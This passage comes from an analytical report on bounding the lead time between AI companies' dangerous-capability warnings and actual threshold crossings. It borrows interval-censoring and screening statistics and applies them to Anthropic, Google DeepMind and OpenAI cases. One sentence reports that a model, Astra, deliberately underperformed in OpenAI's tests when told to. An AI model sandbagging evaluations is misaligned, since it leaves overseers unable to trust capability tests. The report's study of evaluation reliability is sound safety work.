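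The ratio would also be hard to apply to a frontier model. Howe's runs have one starting point and a steady routine, so "1.19 times the step of the alarm" has a clear meaning. Frontier developers train in several stages with different data and methods, and often build a new model on an older one, so they would have to decide where to start counting steps. That choice would change the forecast. Howe advises measuring a new ratio for each setting and rechecking it after any change that could alter the pace of training.

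## What can be stated about lead time

Howe could calculate a typical lead time because each of 80 small training runs had a recorded alarm and a recorded crossing. A frontier developer has a single series of models, tests only some of them, and never observes the crossing. The dates of its findings still limit the possible lead times. These limits can be calculated by subtraction if the findings are correct, but if some may be wrong, the dates give only probabilities.

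### Limits from four dates

Let N be the date of the last valid rule-out, P the date of the first valid positive finding, W the date of the warning and C the crossing date. (N, P and C are the L, R and T of the first section, renamed so that nobody takes L for the lead time.) N and P are the dates on which the tested checkpoints came into existence. A rule-out is valid if the model really was below the threshold and the company had no stronger model at the time. The crossing came after N and no later than P:

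N < C ≤ P

Subtracting W from each term gives the range for the lead time:

N − W < C − W ≤ P − W

Suppose a company issues a warning on March 1, finds its best model below the threshold on May 1, and finds a new model above it on October 1. The lead time was more than two months and at most seven. The range is five months wide because the two findings are five months apart. An earlier warning would have raised both limits but left the range just as wide.

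A company can prove that its warning came in time only if a valid rule-out follows the warning; a later positive finding is not enough. If the last rule-out in this example had come on January 1, the lead time would be between minus two and seven months, so the warning might have been late. Proving that a warning was late requires a positive finding about a checkpoint that existed before the warning. The test can happen years later if the company kept the checkpoint. The lead time has no upper limit without a positive finding and no lower limit without a valid rule-out.

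When a company announces that an existing model meets a threshold, the crossing happened on or before that day, so the time from warning to announcement is the maximum lead time. For Astra, OpenAI's warning came 25 days before the Critical rating, so the lead time was at most 25 days, and was negative if Astra crossed the threshold before the warning. The exception is Anthropic's November 2026 finding about AI research, which concerned future models, so the crossing may come after the announcement.

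### When the warning sign has no exact date either

A warning has a known date, but the sign that prompted it may be older. Suppose tests show no sign of trouble on January 1 and a clear sign on April 1, when the company issues its warning. Its best model is below the threshold on July 1, and a new one is above it on October 1. The lead time, counted from the warning, is three to six months. The delay between the sign's appearance and the crossing is less certain. If the sign appeared at time S, after date a and no later than date b, then

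N − b < C − S < P − a

which gives three to nine months here. The company needs this longer calculation to find out how much notice the sign could give if testers looked for it constantly.

Epidemiologists call such a delay doubly interval-censored. They face the same problem with incubation periods, because they rarely know exactly when a patient was infected or when symptoms began. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) advises against replacing each interval with its midpoint, because this may bias the result. In the example, the midpoints would give a delay of six months, although three or nine months would fit the tests almost as well.

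The problem hardly matters in Howe's runs. If Howe tested every 25 steps, a measured gap of 975 steps could be off by at most 25 steps in either direction. Tests of frontier models are often months apart, so the error can be as large as the gap itself.

False test results add to the uncertainty. *Estimating the duration of RT-PCR positivity for SARS-CoV-2* (2025) studies infections whose exact start and end dates are unknown, and allows for a false negative on the test that seems to mark the end.

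### Tests that miss a crossing

Suppose a crossing is equally likely at any time in a 12-month period, and a developer tests its best model at months 3, 6 and 9. Each test has a 70% chance of detecting a crossing that has already happened, independently of the other tests, and never gives a false positive. The first two tests are negative and the third is positive.

| Crossing between | Chance of getting these results | Probability given the results | Lead time of a warning at month 4 |
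|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 and 3 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 | 6% | −4 to −1 months |
| Months 3 and 6 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 22% | −1 to 2 months |
| Months 6 and 9 | 0.7 | 72% | 2 to 5 months |
| Months 9 and 12 | 0 | 0% | 5 to 8 months |

A crossing in the first three months is unlikely but possible, because it would require two misses followed by a detection. Dividing each chance in the second column by their total, 0.973, gives the probabilities.

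A developer who trusted every result would place the crossing between months 6 and 9. If it had issued a warning at month 4, it would report a lead time of two to five months, with a 72% chance of being right. There is about a 14% chance that the warning came less than two months before the crossing, and about a 14% chance that it came after. The latter figure adds the 6.5% chance of a crossing in the first three months to a third of the 21.6% chance for the next three.

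Medical statisticians use the same method. Deng, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Semiparametric Analysis of Interval-Censored Data Subject to Inaccurate Diagnoses*, study the onset of Alzheimer's disease, which doctors often misdiagnose in both directions. Their formula has two error rates. The sensitivity, p, is the chance of a positive result once the disease is present, and the specificity, q, is the chance of a negative result before then. For each possible period of onset, they multiply one factor per test:

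- q for a negative result before the onset, or 1 − q for a positive one
- p for a positive result after the onset, or 1 − p for a negative one

When diagnosis has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 55%, a patient's diagnoses can alternate between positive and negative, so nobody can tell for certain which two visits the onset fell between.

False positives matter for AI too, because a model can pass a proxy test without having the real-world ability. If each test in the example gave a false positive 10% of the time, the four probabilities would be 7%, 21%, 63% and 9%. The chance of a late warning would stay at about 14%, but there would be a 9% chance that no model had crossed the threshold by month 9. The developer's P would then be invalid.

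A fixed sensitivity is also a simplification. *Interpreting HIV diagnostic histories into infection time estimates* (Grebe, Facente and colleagues, 2019) treats an HIV test's sensitivity as rising with the time since infection. It summarizes each test by its typical delay and moves the date of each result back by that delay. A patient who tests negative on June 1 with a test that has a 20-day delay was probably not infected before May 12.

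Something similar may happen with AI, because a model barely above a threshold is probably the hardest to recognize. If Google DeepMind's cyber tests typically missed a crossing until models had improved for another two months, the lower limit on its lead time would drop from 8.8 months to 6.8.

### Failures with a shared cause

The example assumed that the tests fail independently, which is unlikely in practice. A team that lacks a useful technique in March may still lack it in June. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators who get three weeks or less usually have no time to build special tools or rerun failed tests. Several groups may therefore miss the same ability. A model that deliberately underperformed, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests when told to, could also spoil every test at once.

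The effect depends on how long the shared cause lasts. The next table keeps the 70% sensitivity and the same three results.

| How the tests fail | Months 0 to 3 | Months 3 to 6 | Months 6 to 9 | Chance that a warning at month 4 was late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 6% | 22% | 72% | 14% |
| Months 3 and 6 together, month 9 separately | 19% | 19% | 62% | 25% |
| All three together | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

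The middle row describes a team that changes its method between months 6 and 9, perhaps by adding a better tool. If the old method could not detect the ability, both tests that used it would have been negative whether or not the ability was present, so the second negative result adds little to the first. The chance of a late warning rises to 25%.

In the last row, the team uses the same method throughout, and the method either works or doesn't. The positive result at month 9 shows that it works, so the earlier negative results are reliable. A developer that gets its first positive result with a new method should therefore rerun that method on older checkpoints before relying on the rule-outs for those checkpoints.

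Google DeepMind's record shows how much the chance of repeated misses depends on whether the errors are independent. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had already met the critical cyber level in March 2025, all five of the company's verdicts up to February 2026 were wrong. The company has not published a sensitivity for these tests, but 70% can serve as an illustration. At that sensitivity, the chance of five misses is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, if the errors were independent, and 30% if they all had one cause. The actual chance would probably be between these two figures. The company introduced harder tests in November 2025, which makes a single cause less likely, but it relied on expert judgment throughout.

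### A model of missed danger levels

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the same problem with levels of danger. They put all dangers on one scale. The true level of the best AI system, y_t, rises over time, and the testers' estimate is the highest level that any of their tests detects. The testers have a detection rate r(u) at each level u, which is high where they have many good tests. The probability that their estimate is no higher than some level y is

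F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

with the integral running from y up to the true level y_t. If the threshold is at y* and the detection rate above it is a constant k, the chance that the testers have not yet noticed the crossing is

exp(−k(y_t − y*))

so it shrinks as the true level moves past the threshold.

In the illustration, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, rises by one level per time step, and crosses the threshold at 5. The expected delay before detection is 0.5 steps with good tests and 1.5 steps with a quarter of that detection rate. These delays fit rates of k = 2 and k = 0.5. At the lower rate, the chance that testers still haven't noticed the crossing when the danger reaches level 10 is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%.

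This delay is the difference between the lead time that a company seems to have had and the one it really had:

C − W = (P − W) − (P − C)

If each step took three months, a delay of 1.5 steps would last 4.5 months. A company that counted five months from its warning to its first positive finding would then have had, on average, a real lead time of about two weeks.

Bova and colleagues then let the detection rate fall to 0.1 above level 6, as if the testers had run out of hard tests. For the weaker set of tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 40%. But the expected delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the average includes only crossings that the testers detect.

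An average of the delays of known crossings would be too short, because the slowest cases would still be missing. Epidemiologists made this mistake early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people with long incubation periods had not yet fallen ill. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate of the mean incubation period that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after a correction for the missing cases.

Results are worst when the threshold is in a range that tests cover poorly. In the illustration, the chance of missing the crossing then exceeds 80%. Anthropic's biological threshold, with its "zone of ambiguity", seems to be in such a range.

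Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level of danger and harder ones. The easier tests provide warnings, and the harder ones shorten the delay before a positive finding. But their model cannot yet provide a lead time for a real company, because it assumes no false positives and, as the researchers concede, detection rates are hard to work out from published evaluations.

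### Why one crossing cannot reveal its place in the interval

The worked example assumed that a crossing was equally likely in every month, and the test results can't confirm this. Let G(t) be the probability that the crossing has happened by time t. If the tests are perfect, the probability of a negative result at N and a positive one at P is

G(P) − G(N)

This reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the probability falls between N and P, however it is spread, so a theory that the crossing came the day after N fits the results exactly as well as a theory that it came on P.

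The statistician Bruce Turnbull proved the general version of this in 1976. Toloba, Langohr and Gómez Melis (2026) extend his method in *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* and reach the same limit. The data determine how much probability belongs to each interval, but not how that probability is distributed within it. Toloba et al. spread it evenly, which they call a convenient choice.

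Statisticians can do better when they have many events. Toloba and colleagues reanalyze a trial of HIV treatment in which doctors knew only that a drug had stopped working at some time between two visits. Patients had different visit dates, so their intervals overlapped, and combining them showed when failures were common. An AI company, however, crosses a given threshold only once. A rival's crossing is a separate event, usually of a differently worded threshold, so pooling the two would not help much.

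Any single date inside the interval therefore comes from an assumption. Grebe and colleagues use the midpoint as their best estimate, although they describe the probability as a plateau without a real peak. *A New Method for Estimating the Number of Undiagnosed HIV Infected* gives two estimates, one assuming infection at a random time between the tests and one assuming infection on the day after the last negative test. A developer could likewise report an average-case lead time and a worst-case lead time just above N − W.

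The even spread is also doubtful if the test dates depend on what the testers suspect. Toloba and colleagues describe a doctor who brings a patient back early because the last result was close to the limit. Google DeepMind similarly runs extra tests after an exceptional jump in ability. If such a test is positive, the crossing probably came with the jump, near the end of the interval, and the lead time is longer than the average case suggests.

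### The comparison with cancer screening

Cancer researchers also use the term "lead time", for the period between detection by screening and the later date when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. Nobody can observe that later date in a patient whose cancer is found by screening, because the diagnosis has already happened. The AI threshold crossing does happen, unlike the diagnosis from symptoms, but in both cases one of the two dates that define the lead time can't be observed.

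Researchers instead estimate lead time by comparing large groups. Vratanar and Pohar Perme (2026), in *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, used the gradual introduction of breast screening in Slovenia, where some women were invited years before others. Their data included 4,285 cancers among invited women and 10,801 among the rest. They looked for the lead time that best explained the differences in when the cancers appeared, and estimated an average of 1.8 years (95% interval 1.3 to 2.9) for cancers that would have progressed. Their method needs a few thousand cases in each group to give stable results. AI has only a few crossings and no comparison group of companies that develop similar models without testing them.

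Estimates of lead time depend on assumptions, even with data from thousands of cases. When Vratanar and Pohar Perme assumed that every cancer found by screening would eventually cause symptoms, the estimated average rose to 3.8 years. Their preferred model treats 30% of these cancers as non-progressive.

Draisma and Rosmalen (2013), in *A note on the catch-up time method*, found an even wider spread for prostate cancer. They estimated how long a tumor is detectable before it causes symptoms, and got 6.8, 8.2 or 11.6 years from the same Rotterdam data, depending on the method. The statistical error on the 6.8-year estimate was only about four months either way. They concluded that uncertainty about the model was greater than statistical uncertainty.

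A warning may never be followed by a crossing, just as some cancers never progress. For example, a company might stop developing its models, or change the threshold before they reach it. The lead time of such a warning is undefined, but leaving these cases out would make alarms look more reliable than they are.

### The limits in three cases

The table applies the limits to Anthropic's biological threshold, Google DeepMind's cyber level and OpenAI's Critical cyber level. The companies' findings are assumed to be correct unless a row gives a different assumption. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on July 9, so GPT-5.6 Sol existed by that date.

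| Case | Warning (W) | Last rule-out (N) | First positive (P) | Lead time | Was the warning in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological, from its first warning | February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 | About 0 to 18 months | Probably, but possibly only just |
| Anthropic, biological, from the release of Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Same | Same | −3 to 15 months | Unknown |
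| Google DeepMind, cyber | May 9, 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | None | More than 8.8 months | Yes |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | August 7, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, by July 9, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 1, 2026 | −29 to 25 days | Unknown |
| OpenAI, if the Astra version tested in early August was equally capable | Same | Same | August 6, 2026 | −29 to −1 days | No |

Anthropic published its first warning and its last rule-out together, in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. N and W are almost the same date, so the lower limit on lead time is close to zero. If the model Anthropic cleared was above the threshold, the warning was late. The upper limit of 18 months also assumes that the 2025 and 2026 definitions describe the same threshold.

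The table omits OpenAI's June 2025 warning about biology because that warning has no P. More than a year later, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI was still only "treating" its models as High in biology.

The evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical includes tests on real browsers. OpenAI reported in its preview of Sol that the model found flaws in Chromium and Firefox, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack on its own. The company limited this finding to "the conditions tested".

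The figure of −29 days is still optimistic, because OpenAI may already have had a stronger research model than Sol. If the last valid rule-out was GPT-5.5 in April, the lower limit is about minus four months. OpenAI also rated an updated version of Sol as High in August, but that can't move N forward because the company already had Astra.

### A form for reporting lead time

A company could report each warning with six entries. The example uses Google DeepMind's cyber level as of February 2026.

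| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold version | Cyber uplift level 1; warning under version 2 of the framework, last rule-out under version 3 |
| Last valid rule-out (N) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026; checkpoint date not published |
| First valid positive finding (P) | None |
| Warning (W) | May 9, 2025 |
| Assumed test sensitivity | Not published; 70% with independent errors, for illustration |
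| Resulting range | More than 8.8 months if every rule-out is correct; more than 5.8 months if the last one is wrong |

The threshold version comes first on the form because Google DeepMind revised its framework between the warning and the last rule-out. A company that rewrites a threshold should start a new form and keep the old one.

The assumed sensitivity shows how reliable each limit is. At 70% sensitivity, the February test had a 30% chance of missing a crossing that happened after November. For a crossing between August and November, the chance that two tests both missed it was 9%. To calculate the probability of a late warning from these error rates, the company would also have to state how likely it thought a crossing was in each period, as the worked example did.

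A company could estimate the sensitivity by running its test on models that everyone agrees are above the threshold, but the estimate would probably be too high, since borderline models are harder to detect. The threshold also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the test. *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests* points out that a test cannot miss a condition that doctors define by the test's own result. The same applies to a threshold defined only as a score on a fixed list of tasks.

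Charniga and colleagues wrote a similar checklist for infectious disease research. They ask researchers to publish estimates with and without the correction for cases not yet observed, and to include an interval with each one. An AI company could report the range calculated for perfect tests next to the range calculated for its assumed test sensitivity, so that readers who distrust the assumption can still use the dates.

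### Are the ranges too wide to be useful?

A critic could object that a company can't judge whether its alarm works from a lead time of "between zero and 18 months." If safeguards take three months to build, that range includes both far too little notice and far more than enough. Managers and regulators also have to make decisions, and they may prefer one rough figure to a range that seems consistent with any conclusion.

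Whether a range is too wide depends on how much time the company needed. Suppose each company needed three months. Google DeepMind's lower limit of 8.8 months means that it had enough time, if its last rule-out is correct. OpenAI's upper limit of 25 days means that it did not, whatever the exact crossing date. Three months falls inside Anthropic's range, so that range is too wide to settle the question.

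In an unresolved case, a company can plan for the lower limit. Anthropic did so in effect when it prepared its safeguards before it knew whether the next model needed them, and it found the burden reasonable. This policy is harder to defend for more burdensome measures, such as halting development. A company that always assumed the worst case might stop work for months over a threshold that its models would not reach for another year. It would have to weigh what it would lose by waiting against the probability of a late warning, which requires assumptions about sensitivity and timing that many people would rather avoid.

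The range can also show whether a company should set its next alarm lower, but only if the company has said how much notice it was aiming for. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's policy mentions a "safety buffer" without giving its size, so outsiders can't compare the 8.8 months with what the company intended.

A developer that keeps its checkpoints can partly narrow the interval by testing them again, whereas doctors can't re-examine a patient as he was months ago. Each retest of a checkpoint from the middle of the interval halves it, if the test is reliable and models don't lose the ability once they have it. Three retests would reduce the 54 days between Sol's system card and the Astra verdict to about a week, and five would reduce Anthropic's 18 months to less than three weeks. Each retest might take OpenAI a few days of computing, but Anthropic would need a new laboratory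 trial with beginners each time, which might again give no clear answer.
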